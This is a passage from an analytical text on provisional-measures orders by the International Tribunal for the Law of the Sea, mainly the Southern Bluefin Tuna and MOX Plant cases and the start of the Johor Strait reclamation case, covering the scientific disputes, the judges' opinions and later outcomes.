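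Other limits remain. Article 60 gives a tribunal no jurisdiction over a dispute that requires it to decide whether an area lies within national jurisdiction, so a respondent could defeat a request on jurisdiction by claiming the waters as its own. Article 59 lets the parties refer a technical disagreement to an expert panel only if they agree to set one up. The agreement also creates a compliance committee, which Cruz Carrillo describes as facilitative, non-adversarial and non-punitive. Its detailed rules are left to the parties' first conference, due in January 2027.

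The impact assessment rules are probably the most promising basis for an environmental request. If a state allowed a company to run a large mid-ocean experiment without the required assessment, another party could allege a breach and ask a tribunal to stop the experiment until judgment. The request could rely on the risk to the sea rather than on any loss to that party. The party would still need evidence of imminent and serious harm, as Côte d'Ivoire did, and the missing assessment might have been the best source of it.

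## The Southern Bluefin Tuna order, which capped catches

The tuna case of 1999 was the first in which ITLOS had to decide whether to restrain an activity while scientists disagreed about its effects. Southern bluefin mature late, and they can live for 40 years and weigh 200 kilograms. In 1999 a single fish could sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The species spawns in only one area, south of Java. Young fish migrate down the west coast of Australia into its southern waters, where Australian boats net them. Older fish spread across the southern oceans, where Japanese boats catch them on longlines (fishing lines with many baited hooks).

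### A shrinking stock and a deadlocked commission

Two histories of the dispute, Serdy's *The Other Australia/Japan Dispute on Living Marine Resources* and Hayashi's *The Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases*, give the same quota figures, though Serdy worked on Australia's legal team and Hayashi on Japan's. The worldwide catch peaked at more than 81,000 tonnes in 1961. In 1985 Australia, Japan and New Zealand set their first joint limit, 38,650 tonnes, but the stock kept shrinking. In 1988 their scientists advised that the only safe catch was zero, and that governments unwilling to accept this should at least halve the quotas. The governments halved them, and in 1989 cut the total again to 11,750 tonnes a year: 6,065 for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand.

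In 1993 the three countries adopted the Convention for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, which created a commission to set the total catch and each member's share. The commission aimed to rebuild the parent stock (the fish old enough to breed) to its 1980 level by 2020. It could act only by unanimous vote.

In 1995 Japan asked to raise the total catch by 6,000 tonnes. When the other members did not agree, it proposed an experimental quota of the same size, which it was willing to reduce if the commercial total went up. According to the hearing transcript published by ITLOS, William Campbell, who represented Australia, argued from this pattern that the experiments were commercial fishing in disguise. In 1996 the commission agreed on principles for experimental fishing, which required any programme to be a joint effort and not to jeopardise the stock's recovery.

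The members renewed the 1989 quotas through 1997 but could not agree on quotas for 1998 or 1999. Australia and New Zealand argued that the old quotas still applied. Japan replied that no quota could bind a country that had not consented to it. Japan caught 1,464 tonnes on top of its old quota in a pilot programme that ran from 10 July to 31 August 1998.

The three governments then spent several months trying to design a joint programme with help from independent scientists. The talks failed, and on 1 June 1999 Japan began the first of three annual rounds of fishing on its own. Campbell assumed a catch of 2,000 tonnes that year, a third of Japan's regular quota, and valued that catch at $30 million to $50 million on the Japanese market.

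Matthew Slater, one of Japan's lawyers, said at the hearing that Australia and New Zealand had been prepared to accept a joint programme of 1,200 to 1,500 tonnes above the quotas, with each country taking a share in proportion to its quota. On those figures the two sides were only 500 to 800 tonnes apart, although they also disagreed about who should catch the fish and how. The offer is hard to reconcile with the view that any extra catch was dangerous, and it also weakens Japan's complaint that the other two had negotiated in bad faith.

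### What the scientists disagreed about

Nobody disputed that the stock was in poor condition. A parent stock below 20% of its size before fishing began is a common sign of serious overfishing, and Campbell said that assessments typically put the southern bluefin parent stock at 6% to 12%. Recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock each year, was about a third of its 1960s level.

The two sides' scientists disagreed about the stock's future. Japan's scientists thought it was already recovering and could support larger catches, while those from Australia and New Zealand thought recovery was less likely and feared further decline.

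Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret catch rates. Scientists can't count tuna directly, so they estimate abundance partly from the number of fish that boats catch for a given amount of effort. By the 1990s the Japanese fleet had stopped fishing in many areas, which left gaps in the data. A good catch rate in the remaining areas could mean that tuna were recovering everywhere, or that the boats had followed the surviving fish into a smaller part of the ocean. A scientist who assumed that the abandoned areas held as many fish as the others would estimate a much larger stock than one who assumed that they were nearly empty.

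Japan's programme was meant to fill the gap by fishing in the abandoned areas. Japan said the extra catch would pose no further threat to the stock and the data were needed to estimate its recovery more reliably. Australia and New Zealand said catches on this scale could endanger the stock's existence.

James Crawford, who argued the scientific part of Australia and New Zealand's case, said that the number of fish in the abandoned areas explained only a small part of the difference between the forecasts. Other assumptions mattered more, such as how many fish over twelve years old remained, how well a very small stock reproduces, and when the fish begin to breed, which Japanese scientists tended to put at eight years and Australian scientists at twelve or later. He also pointed out that errors in such forecasts compound, because the predicted fish produce more predicted fish.

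Crawford also told the judges that they did not need to resolve the scientific dispute, and that his clients only had to show that their concern was reasonable. If Japan was right and the stock was recovering, a halt would only postpone its extra catch. If Japan was wrong, the extra fishing might contribute to a collapse that later quota changes could not make up for.

This is a good argument for protecting the fish, but it leaves out the value of the data. If the experiment was the way to find out whether the stock was recovering, stopping it because of uncertainty would prolong that uncertainty. How much this matters depends on how much the experiment could reveal.

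### The evidence of John Beddington

Australia and New Zealand called John Beddington, a professor of applied population biology at Imperial College London. Japan relied on written evidence from its expert, Douglas Butterworth of the University of Cape Town.

Before Beddington testified, Slater questioned him about his independence. Crawford called this procedure, a voir dire, unusual for an international tribunal. Beddington said that Australia had first contacted him in mid-July, at about the time it began the arbitration. Neither the tuna commission nor ITLOS had asked for his opinion, and most of his work for international fisheries bodies had been as a member of British delegations. He had not done computer modelling of fish stocks for about ten years. Thomas Mensah, who presided, stopped several of Slater's questions because they concerned the quality of Beddington's work and belonged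 in cross-examination.

Crawford then asked Beddington about six statements he had read to the judges earlier, all from recent reports of the commission and its scientific committee. Their subjects included low recruitment, rising catches by non-members and a very wide range of forecasts for the next 20 years. Beddington accepted five without reservation. He also accepted the sixth, that forecasts made between 1982 and 1993 had consistently been too optimistic, but with what he called an academic quibble. He said nobody knew the true size of the stock, so the old forecasts were too high only by comparison with newer estimates.

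He said he would advise a government to reduce catches and not raise them again until there was clear evidence of recovery. He would give this advice without invoking the precautionary principle, which would call for a larger cut. He conceded that the experiment would reduce the uncertainty, though not by much.

Crawford also showed Beddington a graph from Butterworth's report that plotted recruitment against the size of the parent stock. Butterworth had concluded from it that most of the decline in recruitment was already over. Beddington said he could not understand how Butterworth had reached that conclusion. The latest points on the graph showed recruitment and the parent stock falling together towards zero, the only certain point, since there can be no young without parents.

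The cross-examination exposed some gaps in Beddington's knowledge. He had read the report of a panel of scientists that the three countries jointly chose in 1998 to review the commission's work, but he knew little about how the panel had conducted its review. He had not studied the 1999 negotiations closely. Earlier that day he had admitted that he had not reviewed the results of Japan's 1998 pilot in any detail, which weakens his opinion that the programme would teach scientists little.

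Slater made his best point when he questioned Beddington about young fish. He asked whether it mattered to a fish which country caught it, and Beddington replied that the fish's age, size and location would matter. Beddington agreed that a tonne of young tuna contains more fish than a tonne of adults, and that Australia's fishery took most of the young ones. Australia's regular catch therefore also reduced the parent stock some years later.

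Slater did not challenge Beddington's reading of the graph or his view that the stock was in an extremely poor state. The judges had no questions for him.

### How ITLOS reached its decision

ITLOS gave its reasons in paragraphs 70 to 85 of the order. It first treated fish conservation as part of protecting the marine environment, then recorded in paragraph 71 that the parties agreed the stock was severely depleted. In paragraphs 72 to 74, it set out their conflicting claims about the experiment without choosing between them. It then noted that commercial fishing would continue through 1999 and beyond, and that catches by countries outside the 1993 convention had risen considerably since 1996.

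In paragraphs 77 and 78, the Tribunal concluded that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock, and should cooperate more with the other countries fishing for it. In paragraph 79, it acknowledged scientific uncertainty about which conservation measures to take and noted that the parties did not agree on whether past measures had improved the stock.

ITLOS took the decisive step in paragraph 80, where it said that it "cannot conclusively assess the scientific evidence" yet found that measures were urgently needed to preserve the parties' rights and avert further deterioration of the stock. It could do this because both sides accepted the facts it relied on, namely that the stock was depleted and that fishing was continuing. ITLOS did not find that 2,000 extra tonnes would harm the stock, or say how likely harm was.

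The weakness in this reasoning is that a tribunal can avert "further deterioration" only if the stock would otherwise deteriorate, and Japan argued that it was recovering. ITLOS had just said that the parties disagreed about this, but it seems to have assumed for the time being that the stock would deteriorate. Crawford's comparison of the two possible errors would justify that assumption, but ITLOS did not adopt the comparison or give another reason. It also did not mention Beddington's evidence in this part of the order.

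In paragraph 81, ITLOS said that experimental fishing should not push any country's total catch above the last agreed level, except under criteria that the parties had agreed. Japan's promise to stop its experimental fishing covered only the 1999 round, so ITLOS found provisional measures appropriate in paragraph 85.

### A cap on the catch, with room for experiments

ITLOS prescribed six measures, and its 22 judges voted on each one separately. ITLOS's *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999) lists the votes, and the order names the judges on each side.

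| Measure for all three countries | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Take no action that might aggravate or extend the dispute | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
| Take no action that might prejudice the carrying out of the arbitrators' decision | 20–2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
| Keep annual catches to 5,265 tonnes (Australia), 6,065 (Japan) and 420 (New Zealand), unless they agree otherwise | 18–4 | Zhao, Yamamoto, Vukas, Warioba |
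| Conduct no experimental fishing unless the others agree or the catch counts against the national limit | 20–2 | Yamamoto, Vukas |
| Resume negotiations on conservation without delay | 21–1 | Vukas |
| Make further efforts to reach agreement with others fishing for the stock | 20–2 | Vukas, Warioba |

The first four measures use "shall" and the last two use "should". ITLOS also told each party to report on its compliance by 6 October 1999. Australia and New Zealand had asked ITLOS to require all parties to follow the precautionary principle, but it did not order this.

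Australia and New Zealand mainly asked ITLOS to order Japan to stop its unilateral experimental fishing immediately. ITLOS instead capped Japan's total catch at 6,065 tonnes. Japan could still run an experiment without anyone's permission if it stayed within that limit. Because the cap applied regardless of the purpose of the fishing, ITLOS didn't need to decide whether the programme was genuine research or a disguised commercial catch.

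This also partly answers the objection about lost data. Japan could send boats into the abandoned areas, record what they caught and sell it, as fisheries often do when they use commercial vessels for research. But each tonne caught there would reduce the catch elsewhere by a tonne. A programme that depended on a large additional catch would have to shrink or replace part of the ordinary fishery.

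ITLOS used the 1989 limits, which the three countries had last adopted for 1997, so it did not need to calculate a safe catch. It also required the parties to take account of Japan's 1999 experimental catch when calculating catches for 1999 and 2000. If that catch was 2,000 tonnes and was deducted tonne for tonne, Japan would have 10,130 tonnes left for other fishing over the two years instead of 12,130. Australia and New Zealand had wanted the 1998 catch deducted as well, but ITLOS left it out.

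The agreed catch limits were not necessarily safe for the stock. Beddington had recommended a cut, and six of the judges thought a cut would help. Wolfrum, Caminos and colleagues (1999), in *Joint Declaration of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judges Caminos, Marotta Rangel, Yankov, Anderson*, wrote that the stock would recover better over the longer term if everyone in the fishery caught less in the short term. The order could not make everyone catch less, because it left the parties' regular quotas unchanged and could not bind the other fishing countries.

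### The judges who objected

Budislav Vukas was the only judge to vote against every measure. His *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas* (Vukas, 1999) accepts that the future arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction but finds no urgency. The 1999 round was ending within days whatever ITLOS did, so an immediate ban would save perhaps a hundred tonnes of tuna. The parties had already named two arbitrators and would have the full tribunal in place before the end of the year. Vukas was not convinced that the coming months would decide the fate of the stock. He also noted that nobody who fished for it, including Australia and New Zealand, had offered to reduce their regular catch.

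He was right about the 1999 round. But the order also affected commercial fishing, which was continuing. By counting the experimental catch against the quotas for 1999 and 2000, ITLOS could reduce Japan's catch before the arbitrators were ready to act, and any fish caught in the meantime could not be restored. The next round was a weaker reason for haste, because if it had started in June, as in 1999, the arbitrators would have had time to issue their own interim order.

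Vukas's remark about regular catches is awkward for Australia and New Zealand, but it shows little about the tuna, because a stock can be in danger even if everyone who depends on it keeps fishing. His remaining point, that a few months would not be decisive, is his strongest, and ITLOS never found otherwise. The majority must have thought that urgency requires less than a threat to the stock's survival. Judge Tullio Treves took that view in a separate opinion (ITLOS, 1999), writing that the necessary urgency did not concern the danger of a collapse.

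In *Declaration by Judge Warioba*, Joseph Warioba (1999) objected to the tonnages. He argued that ITLOS had no basis for setting a total catch, since it had admitted that it could not conclusively assess the evidence, and that it should leave this to the arbitrators.

One answer is that ITLOS went back to the last total catch the parties had accepted rather than setting a new one. However, Japan denied that the old quotas still applied, and Australia and New Zealand had asked the arbitrators to hold Japan to them. The order temporarily gave Australia and New Zealand much of what they hoped to win from the arbitration. Even Edward Laing, who voted for all six measures, conceded in his separate opinion that one or two of them came rather close to questions that were for the arbitrators to decide.

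A better answer is that ITLOS would have affected the catch whatever it decided. If it had refused the request, Japan could have kept fishing above the old quota, with no firmer scientific basis than the cap had. The cap at least rested on the parties' past agreement, and they could agree to replace it at any time. Warioba's argument would be stronger against a tribunal that invented its own figure.

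The other critics did not dispute the urgency, and their written opinions did not dispute the tonnages. Gudmundur Eiriksson opposed only the two general measures, against aggravating the dispute and prejudicing the arbitrators' decision. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Eiriksson*, he considered them too vague to be binding, because a government could not be sure whether they covered actions such as closing ports to another country's fishing boats. He supported the catch limits because they were clear and specific. His criticism is fair, since an order to stay below 6,065 tonnes is clearer than an order not to make things worse.

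Yamamoto and Park (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judges Yamamoto and Park*, complained of unequal treatment because ITLOS had restricted Japan's experiments but had done nothing about what they called Australia's retaliation, its refusal to let Japanese boats visit its ports or fish for other species in its waters. They argued that Australia's restrictions had no purpose once the experiments that prompted them were gone. Soji Yamamoto, the Japanese judge, voted against both the catch limits and the restriction on experiments, while Choon-Ho Park voted for both.

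The dates do not quite fit their argument. According to the passage they quote from Japan's written response, Australia's refusal dated from the start of 1998, when there were no agreed quotas. Fishing under the pilot programme did not begin until July, so the refusal can't have been retaliation for it. But the order restored the quotas for the time being, so there was still a case for asking Australia to reopen its ports, though Japan had not included this in its own request for measures.

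### What later assessments showed

The arbitrators decided on 4 August 2000 that they had no jurisdiction, as Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case* reported, so no tribunal ever ruled on the disputed science. The tuna commission's later stock assessments are therefore the best check on the two sides' forecasts.

The recovery Japan expected did not come in the following decade. The commission's scientists later placed the stock's low point around 2009, ten years after the order. The commission cut the total catch to an average of 9,449 tonnes a year for 2010 and 2011, and from 2011 it set limits using an agreed formula. Its scientists then estimated the stock's capacity to reproduce at about 13% of the unfished level in 2017, 20% in 2020 and 23% in 2023. These figures are not directly comparable with the 6% to 12% that Campbell gave in 1999, because the scientists have changed both their models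 and what they measure. But the upward trend is clear, and it fits Beddington's advice to cut catches first and wait for evidence of recovery.

The assessments support the pessimists' view of the stock more than their view of the experiment, because they cannot show what three full rounds of extra fishing would have done. The data from the 1990s may also have been wrong. A review for the commission concluded in 2006 that Japanese boats might have caught far more over many years than Japan had reported, which would mean fishing pressure on the stock was greater than either side had assumed. Serdy also mentions possible excess catches by Australia, because of how it counted farmed fish and tuna caught by boats pursuing other species.

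Japan was right that the stock could eventually support much larger catches, and the Australian scientists had never denied this. According to Serdy, the commission's scientists estimated in 2014 that a rebuilt stock could yield 30,000 to 36,000 tonnes a year, around three times the total in the order. This supports Crawford's argument that restraint would only postpone Japan's extra catch. But he had told the judges that the delay would be "for a while", and the stock took about ten years even to start recovering.

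## The MOX Plant order, which required cooperation instead of suspension

When the MOX Plant case reached ITLOS two years after the tuna case, Ireland and the United Kingdom disagreed about almost all of the science. The plant was at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the north-west coast of England, and its operator was British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which the British government owned.

A neighbouring plant, THORP, separated plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The new plant was to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel by mixing plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, pressing the mixture into pellets and assembling them into fuel rods. Ireland's *Request for Provisional Measures and Statement of Case* (2001) put the plant's maximum output at 120 tonnes a year, all of it for export at the time because no British reactor used MOX. BNFL finished the building in 1996 and later tested it with uranium.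 The British government authorised the plant on 3 October 2001, and BNFL planned to introduce plutonium around 20 December, a step the parties called commissioning.

### What Ireland feared

The Irish Sea was already contaminated. Ireland cited a report for the European Parliament which estimated that seabed sediments held 250 to 500 kilograms of plutonium from Sellafield. Sellafield is 112 miles from the Irish coast, but Irish boats fished within six miles of the site. Ireland expected the new plant to add its own discharges, intensify the other work at Sellafield and bring more ships carrying plutonium through the Irish Sea. It also feared accidents and, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September, terrorism.

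BNFL's record made these fears harder to dismiss. In 1999 it emerged that workers at a smaller MOX facility on the site had reused old data sheets instead of measuring the fuel pellets. British nuclear inspectors concluded that this could not have happened in a plant with a proper safety culture.

Ireland claimed that UNCLOS entitled it to the United Kingdom's cooperation, a proper assessment of the plant's environmental effects, and freedom from further radioactive pollution. The only environmental statement for the plant dated from 1993.

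Ireland said that commissioning would be a "near-irreversible" step because plutonium would contaminate the equipment. Stopping the supply of plutonium would not undo the contamination, and cleaning the equipment would be difficult and expensive. Ireland also claimed a right to a proper assessment before the plant started, which it would lose once the plant was running. This legal argument did not depend on how much radiation escaped.

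### The British answer

The United Kingdom (2001) replied in writing that the radioactive content of any discharges would be "infinitesimally small". Making MOX is a dry process, so the liquid waste would come from activities such as washing floors. BNFL calculated that a year's discharges would give the most exposed members of the public the same dose as two seconds in an airliner at cruising altitude, or nine seconds in Cornwall, where the granite is naturally radioactive. According to the hearing transcript published by ITLOS, the British attorney general quoted an official estimate that the dose was less than a millionth of natural background radiation.

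The United Kingdom also denied that commissioning was irreversible. It argued that the industry was familiar with the technical difficulties and that BNFL could decommission the plant at its own expense if Ireland won. A suspension, by contrast, would lose BNFL business and might threaten the plant's future, it said.

The British dose figures covered routine discharges from one plant, but not the risk of an accident or an attack, or any additional reprocessing at THORP. The United Kingdom had a much stronger case on routine discharges. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 3* (2003), issued by the arbitrators who took over the dispute, Ireland's attorney general later accepted that the plant's discharges were "not of a significant magnitude". By then Ireland had amended its claim to clarify that it included the consequences of increased activity at THORP.

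### The burden of proof

Ireland argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that the plant would cause no harm, and that the principle should also inform the tribunal's view of urgency. The United Kingdom answered that Ireland had not proved a risk of serious harm, and that the principle did not apply on these facts.

ITLOS recorded the parties' positions on the precautionary principle in paragraphs 71 and 75 of its order. It did not decide whether the principle was binding law, whether it reversed the burden of proof or whether the British evidence would have met that burden. *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* (2001) rejected Ireland's argument, partly because accepting it would make provisional measures almost automatic.

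One can reasonably argue that the operator should bear the burden of proof, because it knows most about its own plant and profits from running it. But nobody can prove that a nuclear plant will cause no harm, so Ireland's version of the rule would have stopped almost any such project. A more workable rule would require the operator to produce a credible risk assessment before starting. That rule would support Ireland's complaint about the 1993 statement more than its argument about discharges.

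In the *Joint Declaration of Judges Caminos, Yamamoto, Park, Akl, Marsit, Eiriksson and Jesus* (2001), seven judges explained why they had not followed the tuna order. They acknowledged that, given the scientific uncertainty, people might have expected ITLOS to preserve the existing situation again. They gave weight to British promises about shipping and to the British statement that commissioning was reversible, but gave more weight to the almost complete lack of cooperation between the two governments, which they thought an order to cooperate could best address.

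The tribunal could also order restraint more easily in the tuna case, because the parties agreed that the stock was depleted and had once agreed on quotas. In the MOX Plant case, Ireland and the United Kingdom agreed on no comparable fact about the Irish Sea, and they had no agreed level of operation to return to because the plant had never handled plutonium.

### From no urgency to a duty to cooperate

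In paragraph 77, ITLOS noted that the United Kingdom hoped to agree quickly on the arbitrators. According to the United Kingdom's written response, if the parties did not agree, the president of ITLOS would have had to appoint the missing arbitrators by 6 February 2002. The period in question was therefore about two months.

Paragraphs 78 and 79 set out the British undertakings. The United Kingdom said that commissioning the MOX plant would result in "no additional marine transports" of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. The plant would export no fuel until summer 2002, and THORP would import no spent fuel in that period under contracts for conversion to MOX. The United Kingdom clarified that "summer" meant October. ITLOS placed these undertakings on record in paragraph 80.

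In paragraph 81, the Tribunal found no urgency in the short period before arbitration and did not explain further. Treves (2001), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, regretted the lack of explanation and suggested it was because neither side's scientific arguments had focused closely enough on whether commissioning the plant could significantly increase radioactivity, or the risk of it, within those few months.

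In *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah*, Mensah (2001) thought ITLOS should not decide whether the plant might cause long-term harm, since the arbitrators would have more time and probably better information. He did not see enough evidence that irreversible harm might occur before they took over. He added that the United Kingdom would bear the greater risk if BNFL went ahead with the plant and the arbitrators later ruled against it.

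The United Kingdom would have borne the cost of dismantling the plant. Ireland would also have borne some of the risk, because a tribunal may be less willing to order a working plant dismantled than to delay its opening, and the operator's spending becomes an argument for letting the plant continue.

In paragraph 82, ITLOS turned to the duty to cooperate, which it based on both UNCLOS and general international law. It treated this duty as a source of rights that the tribunal could preserve. It recalled in paragraph 83 that it could order measures different from those a party requested. In paragraph 84, it said that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the plant's risks and effects and to devise ways of dealing with them.

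All 21 judges, including Ireland's appointee, voted for the resulting measure. It required the two governments to begin consultations "forthwith" in order to:

- exchange further information about the possible consequences of commissioning for the Irish Sea;
- monitor the risks or effects of the plant's operation for the Irish Sea;
- devise, as appropriate, measures to prevent any marine pollution that might result from the plant's operation.

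Each government also had to report by 17 December, three days before the planned commissioning.

### Cooperation as a right

One ground for provisional measures under Article 290 is the protection of rights, but most of UNCLOS consists of duties. Article 197, for instance, requires states to cooperate in drawing up environmental rules, and Article 123 asks states around a semi-enclosed sea, such as the Irish Sea, to coordinate its protection. Wolfrum doubted that every duty in a multilateral treaty gives each party a matching right. But he thought Ireland, as a neighbour on the same sea, had at least a legally protected interest in British cooperation. He also called cooperation the overriding principle of international environmental law, particularly between neighbours.

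Ordering cooperation is useful when the science is in dispute. To show that its right to cooperation is at risk, a state needs evidence that its neighbour is withholding information or refusing to consult. It doesn't first have to prove that the activity is dangerous, which may be impossible without that information.

It is difficult to explain why the order was urgent. Treves inferred that ITLOS had implicitly found the matter urgent for Ireland's procedural rights, though not for its right to be free of pollution. Mensah disagreed because he thought the arbitrators could repair any breach later by ordering the United Kingdom to go "back to the drawing board" or to decommission the plant. If he was right, it is hard to see why ITLOS needed to order cooperation, although he voted for the measure.

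Treves's explanation fits the order better, because a duty to consult "forthwith" makes little sense if the consultation can wait. It also fits the 2026 order of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which treated losing the chance to take part in a decision as irreparable. The same reasoning supports Ireland's claim that an assessment after start-up would come too late. ITLOS did not explain why it protected consultation immediately and left the assessment for later.

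### The case for refusing any order

David Anderson voted for the order but thought that ITLOS should have refused the request and encouraged the two governments to talk. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Anderson*, he writes that this would have followed the ICJ's approach in the 1991 Great Belt case between Finland and Denmark. The plant's discharges would be small and Ireland was more than 100 miles away, so he saw no proof of irreparable prejudice or serious harm before the arbitrators took over.

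Anderson also doubted that Article 123 gave Ireland a strong right to cooperation. It says only that states "should" cooperate and "shall endeavour" to coordinate, and it lets them do so through a regional organisation. The European Community, its atomic energy body Euratom and the commission for the north-east Atlantic already covered the Irish Sea. He thought these arrangements fully covered the monitoring and pollution measures in the order.

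Anderson's reading of Article 123 is persuasive, but ITLOS also relied on general international law, which imposes a broader duty to cooperate. His preferred outcome would have left Ireland with advice that the United Kingdom could ignore. Seven of his colleagues had found almost no cooperation on the plant's environmental effects, despite the regional bodies he listed.

### The case for suspending the start-up

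Alberto Székely, a Mexican lawyer whom Ireland appointed to the bench for this case, wanted ITLOS to suspend the plant's commissioning. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely* (2001), he says he supported the order only so that ITLOS would adopt at least some measure.

His main argument concerned the 1993 environmental statement, which he called "surprisingly empty and superficial". He wrote that it contained unsupported assertions by the plant's own promoter, which nobody had independently validated. It did not specifically assess the effects of discharges on the sea or of transporting nuclear material. He thought this failure alone justified suspending the plant, because assessment is a central tool for preventing environmental harm.

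Székely also complained that ITLOS had looked at the new plant in isolation, although Ireland's case was about adding it to Sellafield. He would have applied the precautionary principle and given Ireland the benefit of the scientific doubt, which ITLOS had in effect given to the United Kingdom.

He also pointed out two apparent contradictions in the order. It required the governments to report three days before the start date, even though that date supposedly did not matter. It also told them to devise measures against pollution, even though ITLOS supposedly believed that pollution would be negligible. The second is less of a contradiction than he suggests, since ITLOS never endorsed the British estimate. A tribunal can be unsure whether a plant will pollute, decline to stop it for two months and still require its neighbours to prepare.

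Székely overstated the weakness of the British evidence when he wrote that the United Kingdom had produced nothing to support its claim that discharges would be tiny. The European Commission had concluded in 1997, after a review by independent experts, that the discharges would have a negligible effect on health. His point about timing is stronger. An environmental assessment is supposed to inform the decision to start, and ITLOS could have protected that purpose with a short delay. However, it would have had to find, at least provisionally, that the 1993 statement was inadequate, which was one of the main questions for the arbitrators.

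### What Ireland gained

Ireland did not get the suspension it wanted, and BNFL began introducing plutonium shortly after the order (Tanaka 2004, *Lessons from the Protracted Mox Plant Dispute*).

Székely counted the shipping undertakings as a gain for Ireland, but they required little of the United Kingdom, which had already told ITLOS that the plutonium for commissioning was at Sellafield and that it planned no exports before summer 2002. Ireland gained a formal record of those plans and a date somewhat later than summer 2002.

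The two governments disagreed about what the undertakings covered before ITLOS issued its order. Ireland expected BNFL to bring back MOX fuel from Japan and use it in the new plant, possibly as early as April 2002. The United Kingdom replied in a letter to the tribunal that its lawyer had been speaking only of transports arising from the plant's commissioning. ITLOS recorded the undertakings without resolving the disagreement.

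In September 2002 the ship Pacific Pintail returned from Japan with MOX fuel containing 225 kilograms of plutonium. The Japanese customer had rejected the fuel because of the falsified records. According to Tanaka, BNFL planned to recover the plutonium and eventually make new fuel from it, and Ireland argued that the voyage was inconsistent with the undertaking. The British reading fits the undertaking's wording better, since the falsification caused the return and the cargo was not spent fuel. But Ireland had worried about plutonium crossing the Irish Sea for any reason, and the undertaking did not prevent this voyage.

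The order to cooperate mattered more because it bound the United Kingdom to consult Ireland about the plant and to report on what it had done. The United Kingdom filed its first report on 17 December and sent Ireland a copy, according to Hansard (2001), the record of the British parliament.

### What the consultations produced

By June 2003 the arbitrators had suspended the main case over questions of European law, and Ireland asked them for further measures. In its written pleadings, it acknowledged some improvement in cooperation since the ITLOS order. But Ireland's *Request for Further Provisional Measures* (2003) sought a long list of information and arrangements, including:

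- monthly figures for the discharges of specific radioactive substances;
- the volume of waste in Sellafield's storage tanks;
- safety reports and details of accidents;
- the results of security reviews since 11 September 2001;
- the routes and timing of nuclear shipments;
- joint emergency planning.

Ireland also asked the arbitrators to prohibit all liquid discharges from the plant. They refused because Ireland had not shown that any harm before their final decision would be serious. The arbitrators, with Mensah again presiding, had far more written material than ITLOS had seen in 2001 and were considering a longer period. Their refusal suggests that the short period covered by the ITLOS order was not the only weakness in Ireland's earlier request, though by 2003 Ireland was no longer seeking an order to prevent the start-up.

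The arbitrators found that the two governments had consulted more since December 2001, but not always as promptly or effectively as they could have. They attributed some of the problems to the lack of secure arrangements between the governments for coordinating all the agencies involved. They recommended that the governments set up such arrangements and review the whole notification system, as the United Kingdom had offered to do. They affirmed the ITLOS measure but did not add to it.

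The arbitrators expressly left open whether the United Kingdom had disclosed enough. The Irish environment minister, Martin Cullen, therefore went too far when he said that the ruling recognised a British failure to cooperate (reported by Martiniussen, 2003, for the environmental group Bellona). The United Kingdom did promise, in a letter the arbitrators placed on record, not to authorise further reprocessing at THORP without a consultation open to Ireland.

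The consultations achieved less on the science. The seven judges had hoped for a common understanding of the evidence, but in 2003 Ireland still alleged serious harm to the sea and the United Kingdom still called the discharges infinitesimal. The arbitrators mentioned no joint monitoring programme or agreed measure against pollution in their order. The two governments went on reporting to the arbitrators until January 2007, when the arbitrators suspended the reporting requirement too, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 5* (2007).

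## The Johor Strait order, which set up an independent expert study

In September 2003, less than two years after the MOX order, Malaysia asked ITLOS to stop a project that was already well under way. Singapore was building new land in the Johor Strait, the narrow stretch of water between the two countries. It had done this elsewhere for decades, and Koh and Lin (2006), in *The Land Reclamation Case*, put the gain over the previous thirty years at 100 square kilometres, from 580 to 680. (Tommy Koh was Singapore's agent, the official who represents a state before the tribunal.)

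### What Malaysia complained about

The works were at opposite ends of the strait. At Tuas, in the west, Malaysia's main complaint was that the new land covered part of its territorial sea around a spot called Point 20. *Separate Opinion of Judge Chandrasekhara Rao* records that Singapore had never accepted that claim and said it had reclaimed the spot 23 months earlier.

Malaysia said the works at Pulau Tekong, an island in the east, were changing the currents, moving sediment and eroding the coast. It said they also threatened jetties and other structures, especially at its naval base at Pularek. Malaysia claimed that its fishermen were catching less, and it wanted to protect its ships' access through the eastern entrance to the strait.

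Malaysia supplied four technical reports. Singapore replied that the reports relied on desk studies and computer models, with too few measurements from the strait, and that none showed that its works had caused the changes. It blamed much of the pollution on Malaysia's own port works and untreated waste.

Singapore also asked why the matter had suddenly become urgent. Work at Tekong had begun by January 2001, but Malaysia first objected to it in April 2002 and handed over its technical studies only when it started the arbitration in July 2003. Malaysia in turn accused Singapore of delay for refusing a meeting of senior officials unless Malaysia first produced new facts or arguments. Chandrasekhara Rao thought it would have been more prudent for Singapore to agree to the meeting.

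Malaysia asked ITLOS to suspend the works at both sites until the arbitrators ruled. It also asked for full information, an opportunity to comment, and negotiations.

### Why Tekong was different from Tuas

In paragraph 72 of its order, ITLOS found that the evidence about Tuas showed neither urgency nor a risk of irreversible damage to Malaysia's claimed rights before the arbitrators ruled. Singapore said most of that area was already substantially filled. Stopping work there would have gained Malaysia little, and the arbitrators could still decide later whose territorial sea it was.

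ITLOS took a different view of Tekong. It noted that nobody had assessed the effects of the works on Malaysian waters (para. 95) and that harm to the marine environment "cannot be excluded" (para. 96).

Singapore denied that any assessment was missing. *Reclamation works* (2005), Lim's article in The Straits Times, reported that Singapore had studied the likely effects before it started work at Tekong and expected no significant impact. According to ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings* (2003), Singapore's lawyer Vaughan Lowe argued that a study can be an environmental impact assessment without being labelled one, and pointed out that UNCLOS never uses the phrase.

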